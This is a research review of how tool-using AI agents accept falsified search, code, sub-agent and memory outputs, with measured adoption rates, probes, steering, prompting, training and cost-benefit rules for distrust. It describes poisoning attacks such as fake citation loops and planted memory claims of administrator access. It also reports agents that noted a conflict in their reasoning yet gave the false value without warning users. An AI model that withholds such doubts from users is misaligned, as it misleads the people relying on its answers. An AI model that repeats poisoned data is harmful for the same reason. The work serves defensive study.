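The *adoption rate* is how often the false content appeared in the agent's final answer when a tool had returned it. The *override rate* is the same rate, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

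| Tool | Correct without tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adoption varied widely around these averages. With code, it ranged from 5% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60% for GPT-5.4 nano, which could solve 94% of the problems on its own. No model resisted false results from all three tools.

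Agents rejected obvious errors more often, but not reliably. With search, they adopted only 12.6% of false answers that belonged to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, but 36.9% of invented names and impossible numbers. With code, they adopted 56% of false results that kept the right sign and 15% of those that reversed it. They also adopted false logarithms (57%) far more often than false sums (13%), probably because a sum is easier to check mentally.

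Yang and colleagues tested four larger models on 90 of the search questions, with one attempt each:

| Model | Correct without search | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The override rates are rough because they come from few questions. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 55%. The adoption rates count only questions on which the agent saw the false answer. Claude Sonnet 5 saw it on 60% of questions and Grok 4.6 on all of them, so Sonnet repeated it on about 36% of all 90 questions and Grok on 49%.

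Harder tasks did not make agents more careful. In one test, agents had to look up a literary fact and use it in a calculation. When their tools returned correct results, they got over 98% of the answers right. When both tools returned false results, agents using a sub-agent and code got 26% right, and those using search and code got 20%.

### When deferring to a tool is reasonable

A high adoption rate does not by itself show poor judgement. Agents use search engines because facts change, and a model trained last year should usually accept a search result that names a new chancellor. Adoption rose from 60% for facts that never change to 77% for facts that change quickly, as one would expect if agents know when their knowledge may be out of date.

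The override rate is a better measure because it covers only questions the model could have answered correctly. It was nearly the same for facts that never change (54%) and fast-changing ones (56%). All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after a search returned false information. The possibility that the fact had changed cannot explain these switches.

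But even overriding a correct answer can be sensible. Suppose an agent's own answers are right 80% of the time and search results are right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The search is right and the agent wrong in 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of cases, the reverse is true in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%, and both are wrong in 1%. When the two disagree, the search is right about four times out of five, so the agent should defer to it. In the experiment the search was always wrong, but the agent wasn't told this. Like the listener in the Tiger problem, an agent can reason correctly from a wrong assumption about how reliable its source is.

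Some of the overridden "correct" answers were probably also lucky guesses. In a further test, agents answered four-option multiple-choice questions about long documents that they could read only through a sub-agent's report, and the override rate was 92%. Without the report, the models got only 40% right, and a model that guesses at random has a 16% chance of being right at least twice in three attempts.

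Two findings are harder to excuse. The first is that agents accepted "11" as the name of a chancellor, which is implausible however reliable the search engine is. The second is that agents treated the same false number very differently depending on how it reached them. Six models adopted 40.2% of false results when they ran the code themselves, but only 1.8% when the user stated the number in the question. Obedience may explain part of this gap, because agents with the tool were told to use it to solve the problem. There was no such gap with search or the sub-agent.

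Ordinary tool errors can also lead agents to abandon correct answers. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about images using visual tools. In 309 cases, the agent had been about to answer correctly but received a wrong output from a tool. It switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). The agents could still see the image, which may explain why the rate is lower than in most of Yang and colleagues' tests. The figure is uncertain because a language model judged which outputs were wrong, and two runs of that judge disagreed on at least one label for 35% of the calls.

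### Noticing without acting

An agent that defers to a tool for good reasons can still warn the user that the tool's answer conflicts with what it knows. Yang and colleagues found such a warning in only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false search or code results. Muse Glimmer 30B gave most of these warnings, in about half of the searches where it adopted a falsehood. Excluding that model, the rate was 1.5%.

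Agents may have noticed false data even when they gave no warning. They often made more tool calls when the results were false, especially with code. Their reasoning gives more direct evidence of whether they noticed. The table covers only cases in which the agent adopted the false value.

| Model and tool | Reasoning mentioned a conflict | Reasoning mentioned the correct value | Final answer warned the user |
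|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think, search | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think, code | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, search | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, code | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, search | 14.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, code | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

With code, Qwen3-30B-Think gave the false value in 355 cases. In 259 of them it had first written down the correct value, and it never warned the user. OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, so the lower figures for GPT-5.4 mini do not show that it noticed less. The "conflict" label is also broad and includes remarks about rounding or formatting.

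The table omits the cases in which agents rejected the false value, so it can't be used to tell how often noticing a conflict helped. Noticing may have helped a great deal. With all three tools, and for both sizes of Qwen3, the versions that reason at length before answering adopted plausible falsehoods less often than the versions that do not. With code, reasoning lowered adoption from 52% to 39% for the smaller model and from 38% to 19% for the larger.

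#### Signs inside the network

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of false data in the models' internal activity. They recorded three models' activity just after the first code result arrived and trained a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to tell true results from false ones. They used only cases in which the agent accepted the result. The probes scored between 0.993 and 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

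This shows that a probe can detect accepted false results, but not that the model represents them as false. A probe can use any difference between the two groups. Agents mostly adopted false results on the harder operations, so the type of problem is itself a clue. Changing the output may also have left numbers with an unusual sign or number of decimal places. A probe trained on one kind of falsification might therefore miss another, and the study didn't test this for search results or summaries.

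If the trace represented distrust, strengthening it should make the agent reject more false results. Yang and colleagues tried this with *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the network's activity as it runs. The pattern was the average difference between its activity after false results and after true ones. They tested it on 100 arithmetic problems not used to calculate the pattern.

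Adding a small amount of the pattern to Qwen3-30B's activity lowered adoption from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy with false results from 23% to 29%, while accuracy with true results stayed at 100%. Four times that amount cut adoption to 3%, but it also cut accuracy with true results to 10%. In Gemma-4-31B, the small amount slightly lowered adoption but cut accuracy with false results from 17% to 7%. Subtracting the pattern, which should have made Gemma more trusting, raised accuracy to as much as 36%. The pattern therefore does not work as a simple control for distrust.

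### Asking agents to be careful

Instructions are easier to change than a model's internal activity. Yang and colleagues tested three additions to the instructions of six models: check the central claim against the agent's own knowledge ("Compare"), make a different follow-up check if a result conflicts with that knowledge ("Verify"), and report any conflict to the user ("Disclose"). The table gives accuracy when tools return true results, then the adoption rate when they return false ones.

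| Tool | Original | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

They recommend "Verify" because it lowered adoption with every tool and barely reduced accuracy. The case against "Compare" is weaker than the averages suggest, at least for search. Nearly all of the accuracy loss on search came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with unfalsified results fell from 91% to 72%. That model also saw the false answer on only about half of the questions, compared with about 90% under the original instructions, so it was probably answering more questions from memory instead of searching. The other five models each lost less than one percentage point or improved.

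The test also gave "Verify" little chance to succeed. A new search returned results rewritten to support the same wrong answer, and a new program's output was off by the same factor. The model could reach the right answer only through its own knowledge or reasoning. A second search might help much more if one source were false and several others were accurate.

Labels on the search results had less effect. When agents had instructions to consider the labels, marking every result as low reliability reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, while adoption was 74.9% when every result was marked as high reliability. Adoption was between 71% and 72% whether the results were attributed to Reuters, Wikipedia, Reddit or X. No label had a clear effect without an instruction to consider it. To label results accurately, a provider would also have to know which ones were unreliable, and an attacker who could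 write the labels would mark the false results as reliable.

### Making the check compulsory

Agents may do better if the system requires a check instead of making it optional. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 mathematics problems and falsified one tool result in each. In one version, the system returned the agent's first answer and asked it to check its reasoning and tool use before submitting again. In two others, the agent could choose whether to call a verifier.

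| Model | No check | Compulsory review | Optional fresh reviewer | Optional check by another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 100% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.5% | 100% | 80.0% | 84.6% |

Agents were nearly always right when they called an optional verifier, but they usually did not call one. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and were right in all 7. They called the other verifier in 19 of 55 trials and were right in 18. Agents may have called the verifiers mainly when the error was easy to spot, so calling them every time might not have worked as well.

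Agents scored perfectly with compulsory review largely because of the test's design. The experimenters falsified only one call, so any further call returned a true result, and agents made a further call in 50 of the 55 trials with compulsory review. In 11 of those 50, they repeated the same call, which would not have helped in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The problems were also easy enough to solve without tools. With compulsory review, each model wrongly questioned a true result in only one of 31 trials.

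Requiring a model to make a statement before it answers can also help when a tool returns unusable data. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi (2026) gave models tool results that were empty, cut short, out of date or otherwise unusable. In 14.1% of responses, the model either stated a value that the result could not support or invented an excuse for not answering. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but reached 45.3% when the tool reported success and returned an unusable value. Adding one sentence that required the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded before answering cut the overall rate to 0.87%.

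Such a statement would probably help less with a plausible false value, because the retrieval does succeed in that case. But the result suggests that models can often recognise bad data yet fail to act on that judgement unless they have to state it first.

### Why training helped so little

Training could in principle teach an agent to act on its doubts without being asked. Yang and colleagues tried four methods on three models. The first, supervised training, had the model imitate successful answers based on honest search results. The second added examples in which a model resisted false results. The third, direct preference optimization (DPO), used pairs of responses to the same false result and trained the model to prefer the one that resisted it. The fourth, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), rewarded correct answers whether the search results were honest or false.

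The first row of the table gives accuracy with honest results and the adoption rate with false ones. The other rows give the changes in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.8 / 83.1 | 94.5 / 68.8 | 95.5 / 67.2 |
| Supervised, honest results | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Supervised, with resistance | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
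| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only DPO reduced adoption in all three models, and two of its three reductions are small enough to be due to chance. A fifth method trained a smaller Gemma model on a teacher model's word probabilities. It slightly raised adoption and cut accuracy with honest results from 93% to between 59% and 73%.

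Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the small scale of their training limits their conclusion. The second method used only 64 examples of resistance, and DPO used 327 pairs. Qwen3-30B wrote the examples for all three models, which may explain why imitating them harmed the other two.

GRPO was also limited because a question provides no training signal when every attempt earns the same reward, and the model made four attempts at each question. If a model adopts a falsehood 83% of the time and its attempts are independent, it adopts the falsehood in all four attempts in 0.83⁴ = 47% of cases. Real attempts at the same question tend to give similar results, so the share was probably higher.

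NoisyAgent, by contrast, improved performance with unreliable tools by about five points on retail tasks. The two results do not contradict each other, because the studies differ in at least three ways:

- **Corruption:** False information was only one of NoisyAgent's four kinds of tool noise, while the search tests used nothing but plausible falsehoods.
- **Task:** NoisyAgent could often recover by trying again or using other information. The GRPO agents learned to answer from a fixed set of search results, and usually only their own knowledge could correct a false one.
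- **Measure:** NoisyAgent's score was the share of tasks completed, while the adoption rate counts the falsehoods that agents repeat.

Results from EchoSpec, the training method for agents that search Wikipedia, suggest that the chance to find the truth matters most. Its agents also trained on plausible falsehoods, but they could usually reach the right page by searching further, and their adoption rate fell to about 30%. But EchoSpec's training was more elaborate than Yang and colleagues', so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

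An experiment could separate these explanations by training four copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps. One copy would train with honest tools, another with tools that fail visibly, and two with tools that return plausible false values. One of those last two could check an honest source, while the other would get the same false value from every source. The experimenters would then test all four copies on false values that stay the same when the agent asks again, both with and without an honest source available. They would record how often each copy adopts the false value, overrides it, warns about it or makes follow-up checks, as well as how often it completes the task.

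If training on visible failures lowered the override rate, NoisyAgent's gains would extend to deception. If the only copy to improve was the one that could reach an honest source during training, and it improved only when it could also reach one in the test, then training would have taught it to look for better evidence rather than to trust its own knowledge. Looking for better evidence would not help against an attacker who controls every source.

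## What it costs an agent to distrust its data

An agent that suspects a search result is false can ignore it, but then it needs a *fallback*, such as answering from its own knowledge. Distrust helps only if the fallback is better than acting on the suspect data. If the data were true, the agent has given up useful information. That loss can be large. On a small grid, agents that used the worst-case rule lost hundreds of points when nobody was attacking them.

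### True, misleading and missing evidence

Comparing an agent's scores when tool results are true and when they are false shows how much harm the false results do, but not whether the agent would have done better without the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that answered questions by searching encyclopedia pages, taking up to eight steps per question. The same agents ran under three conditions, in which searches returned the right evidence, paragraphs from the wrong pages, or nothing. When searches returned nothing, the agent had to rely on what it already knew. The instructions and available actions were the same in all three conditions.

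HotpotQA questions require facts from several pages. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the words in the agent's answer match those in the correct one. In FEVER, the agent judges whether evidence supports a claim. In a smaller test, an agent solved school mathematics problems with a calculator whose false results were typically wrong by about 10% and did not change when the agent repeated a calculation. The figures for FEVER and the calculator test are percentages of correct answers.

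| Task and model | True evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| Calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

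Misleading evidence was worse than no evidence in every test. GPT-4o did best on HotpotQA without evidence, so it had the most to lose. With misleading evidence it used an average of 7.8 of its 8 steps, so it probably ran out of steps on many questions before it could answer. Something similar may have happened on FEVER, where random guessing would score far higher than 11.0% or 3.1%. Much of the damage may therefore come from agents continuing to search rather than believing something false. Only the calculator test used false values. The misleading paragraphs in the other tests were genuine text from the wrong pages.

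Zhang and colleagues also varied the evidence for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. When searches returned only pages on related subjects that did not support the answer, the agent scored 9.5, still well below its fallback score. A better search system raised the score with true evidence to 54.9 but left the score with misleading evidence at 4.8. When only the first search was misleading, the agent scored 39.1, so it could recover from one bad result if it found true evidence afterwards.

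A simple statistical model could often predict failure from features of the agent's first search, such as how many words the query shared with the returned page's title. Given one failed run and one successful run, it rated the failed run as riskier about 80% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 85% for Llama-3.1-8B. It did little better than chance (52%) in runs where true evidence arrived later. An attacker could also easily give a false page a title that matches the query.

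Agents that expressed more doubt in their first step failed more often. An agent can voice doubt without acting on it, as *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) also found with agents that analyse data.

### When the tool is worth using

Zhang and colleagues do not calculate how often a tool can mislead an agent before the agent should stop using it, but their scores allow a simple estimate. Let c be the agent's score with true evidence, m its score when misled, and f its fallback score. If a share q of episodes is corrupted, an agent that always uses the tool scores (1 − q)c + qm on average. An agent that never uses it scores f. Using the tool is therefore better only if

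q < (c − f) / (c − m).

For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, the break-even share is (44.8 − 22.3) / (44.8 − 4.7), or about 56%. For GPT-4o it is (65.8 − 52.7) / (65.8 − 2.8), or about 21%. GPT-4o makes better use of true evidence, but it should stop using the tool at a lower share because it can answer many more questions without it.

These models date from 2024, but results that Yang and colleagues published in September 2026 allow rough estimates for newer ones. On questions about long documents, seven models averaged 40.3% accuracy without a sub-agent's report and 99.2% with a true one. With a false report, they gave the false answer 94.7% of the time, so their accuracy was at most 5.3%. On arithmetic problems, GPT-5.4 nano scored 93.6% alone and 99.7% with true code results, and it adopted 60.4% of false ones. The ranges in the table reflect the uncertainty about m.

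| Task and model | Break-even share of corrupted episodes |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 93% |
| Long documents, seven models | 59–63% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 56% |
| Calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 45% |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 23% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 21% |
| Arithmetic with code, GPT-5.4 nano | 6–10% |

An agent can therefore have good reason to trust one tool and not another. If it cannot read a document itself and has no other source, it should keep using a reporter that lies half the time, but if it can do arithmetic unaided, it should drop a calculator that is wrong one time in ten. Training an agent to resist false results raises m, which raises the break-even share and makes it safer to keep using the tool.

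The rule assumes that each episode is either entirely clean or entirely corrupted. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B still scored above its fallback, so the tool would be worth using even if every episode started that way. The rule also assumes that corruption is equally likely on every question. An attacker who focused on questions the agent could have answered alone would do more harm than the rule predicts. The rule also requires an estimate of q, which is difficult to make if the attacker behaves well until an important moment.

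The rule also counts every wrong answer as equally bad. This is reasonable for a quiz but not for an agent that repairs servers, because a harmful repair can be much worse than no repair. If Qwen2.5-7B lost 100 points when misled, instead of earning 4.7, its break-even share would fall from 56% to 16%.

An agent can do better by deciding case by case whether to trust its data. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) studies agents that get advice from a learned model of their environment. Each agent keeps its own action unless the estimated benefit of changing it clearly exceeds the uncertainty in the estimate. Agents using this rule scored 31 to 58 points higher than agents that always followed the advice. However, the advice in these tests contained ordinary errors, whereas an attacker would try to make harmful advice look beneficial.

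#### Poor evidence without an attacker

Retrieved evidence can make a model less accurate even when nobody has tampered with it. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, asked eight models to judge 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with and without posts retrieved from Reddit. The instructions warned the models that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong, but every model still did worse with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 74.5% of the time without posts, 70.1% with one and 68.6% with five.

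Claude's accuracy fell to 36.0% when it was given only misleading posts. That figure is low partly because Zeng and colleagues classed a post as misleading if it had caused GPT-4 to give the wrong verdict. The results with ordinary retrieval don't depend on this selection, and they show that a source can fail to beat the fallback even before an attacker tampers with it, in which case the agent should not use it.

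### Checks that discard true data

An agent can keep using a tool but check each result and reject the suspicious ones. Zhang and colleagues tried two simple versions of this on HotpotQA, with 30%, 50% or 70% corruption. The first warned the agent that tools might be unreliable, which raised scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points. The second ran each search twice and returned "no results" unless the two results had enough words in common.

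The double search never accepted a false result, but it accepted only 51%, 23% and 8% of results at the three levels of corruption. If corruption affects each search independently, both results are true in 0.7² = 49%, 0.5² = 25% and 0.3² = 9% of cases, which nearly matches the acceptance rates. The check therefore seems to have rejected a true result whenever the other result was false. By this estimate, it discarded about 28% of the true evidence at the lowest level of corruption and 72% at the highest. It also would not protect against an attacker who returned the same false result both times.

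This check raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.5 to 5.9 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 1.7 to 4.8. Llama could answer almost none of the questions without evidence, so it had little to gain when the check removed a false result and more to lose when it removed a true one. The same pattern appeared within Qwen2.5-7B's results. At 70% corruption, the check raised the success rate by 50 points on the 60 questions the model could answer without evidence. On the other 240, it lowered the rate by about 5 points, which could be chance.

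The break-even rule extends to such checks. Suppose a check rejects a share d of false results and a share r of true ones, and the agent uses its fallback after each rejection. The check is worthwhile if

q · d · (f − m) > (1 − q) · r · (c − f).

The left side is what the agent gains by rejecting false results, and the right side is what it loses by rejecting true ones. If 10% of episodes are corrupted and the check catches 90% of them, the gain on HotpotQA at least equals the loss as long as Qwen2.5-7B rejects no more than 8% of true results. The limit for GPT-4o is 38%.

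If d equals r, the condition reduces to the original break-even rule, because the check is no better than ignoring the tool at random. This happened in *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), which studies agents that consult databases of linked facts, some of them false. One defence, a "blind devil's advocate", prompted the agent to reconsider its answer. For all three models tested, it raised concerns about true data exactly as often as about false data. Reporting only its catch rate could have made it look useful.

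The compulsory review that Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi tested did much better, with one mistaken doubt in 31 trials, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 17%. When an agent mistakenly doubts something from a tool that it cannot work out for itself, it may be left without the answer.

### False passages and false citation trails

An agent can distrust what a source says and still waste time following its leads. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents for both misplaced trust and wasted effort, using POTEMKIN, a system that alters tool results before they reach the agent. Their main experiments consisted of more than 11,000 runs with five models from 2024.

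In one kind of attack, agents judged whether claims were true after a search that returned ten passages, up to half of them false. In the other, agents reviewed the research on a topic by following references through a collection of 9,878 real papers, to which the attacker had added fake papers that cited one another in a loop. An agent could enter the loop just by looking up a fake paper, even without believing it. The models that entered the loop spent between 45% and 98% of their lookups on fake papers.

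Zhan and colleagues repeated both attacks on five newer models, with 100 scenarios each. The table gives the share of verdicts that were wrong when half the passages were false, and the share of runs in which the agent entered the loop. The share of wrong verdicts excludes cases where the agent declined to decide.

| Model | Wrong verdicts | Entered the loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
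| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Llama 3 opened a paper and followed its references in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the loop in 7 of those 8, so its low figure for the loop is not evidence of caution. An agent that never uses a tool can't be misled by false results from it, but it also gets none of the tool's benefit.

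Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting one attack does not predict resisting the other. Their main evidence is that a statistical model that learned which features made one attack succeed did little better than chance at predicting the other (0.55 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance). This suggests that the attacks work in different ways, but it does not show that models good at resisting one are no better at resisting the other. They may be better, since among the newer models in the table, the two with the fewest wrong verdicts also entered the loop least often, but there are too few models to be sure. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest wrong verdicts of all and still entered the loop in 58% of runs, so testing for one weakness cannot replace testing for the other.

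Zhan and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of two defences, a filter that removed text to which a language model assigned low probability and an instruction telling agents to scrutinise tool results. When nothing was false, agents completed 83% of tasks without a defence, 48% with the filter and 54% with the instruction. The instruction cut the success rate of attacks using false passages from 41% to 14%. If a successful attack is no worse than a failed task, the instruction gains 27 points under attack and loses 29 otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if attackers target more than about half of all tasks. If a successful attack is ten times as bad as a failed task, the break-even point falls to about 10%.

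#### Distrusting honest uncertainty

Agents can also reject true information because of how it is worded. Zhan and colleagues gave the 2024 models pairs of claims that differed only in how confidently they were worded, such as "results suggest" and "results prove". The models rejected 14.5% of the true claims when hedged and 6.8% when worded confidently. Hedging hardly helped them spot false claims, as they were wrong about 43.1% of these when hedged and 45.7% when worded confidently.

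If agents behave this way, an attacker could discredit a true report by making it sound less certain. But the evidence is limited. Based on the percentages for individual models, the models wrongly rejected about 10 hedged true claims and 5 confident ones, out of roughly 70 each. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 made most of the extra errors, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did equally well with both wordings. The repeat with newer models did not include this test.

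*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested agents whose memory contained a false claim that a user had administrator access. The agents granted access 85% of the time when the memory stated the claim as fact, but less than 25% of the time when it was clearly hedged. Hedging with "I heard" was less reliable, since one model ignored such claims and another treated them as fact. Two widely used memory systems, mem0 and LangMem, removed the hedge when they stored the claim, so the agent never saw it. Because the claim was always false, the study does not show how often agents would wrongly reject hedged claims that are true.

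### What a test of distrust should report

Suppose two agents each repeat 20% of the false results they receive, but one rejects 5% of true results and the other rejects 40%. A test that contains only false results would give them the same score. To show whether distrust does more good than harm, a test needs to measure performance with true data, performance under attack, fallback performance in the same set-up, and how often the agent rejects true data.

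Evaluations should report the rate of wrong rejections separately, because performance with true data can hide it. In Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's test, accuracy with true results stayed at 100% under compulsory review, even though the agents sometimes doubted a correct tool. The fallback score matters because it shows how much performance an agent loses by rejecting data. Zhang and colleagues measured this score inside the same loop of actions and observations, which is fairer than questioning the model in a separate conversation with different instructions. POTEMKIN's results with Llama 3 show that evaluations should also report how often the agent used the tool at all.

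*Trust No Tool* (2026) offers one way to count wrong rejections. Its benchmark pairs each malicious task with a safe one that looks nearly the same but adds a safeguard, such as a review step, so an agent that refuses both has not detected the attack.

Even these figures do not show whether agents avoided a falsehood because they recognised it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) compared agents that searched the web with agents that received a fixed set of pages. Searching made agents less likely to endorse a poisoned recommendation, but it did not consistently help them explain why the evidence was unreliable, and it could slightly reduce their usefulness. With a defence in place, agents obtained solid checking evidence in about 17% of cases at every level of poisoning, but they endorsed the poisoned recommendation in 28.6% of cases at the simplest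 level and 38.6% at the most sophisticated. Measuring only how often agents checked their sources would not have revealed this difference.
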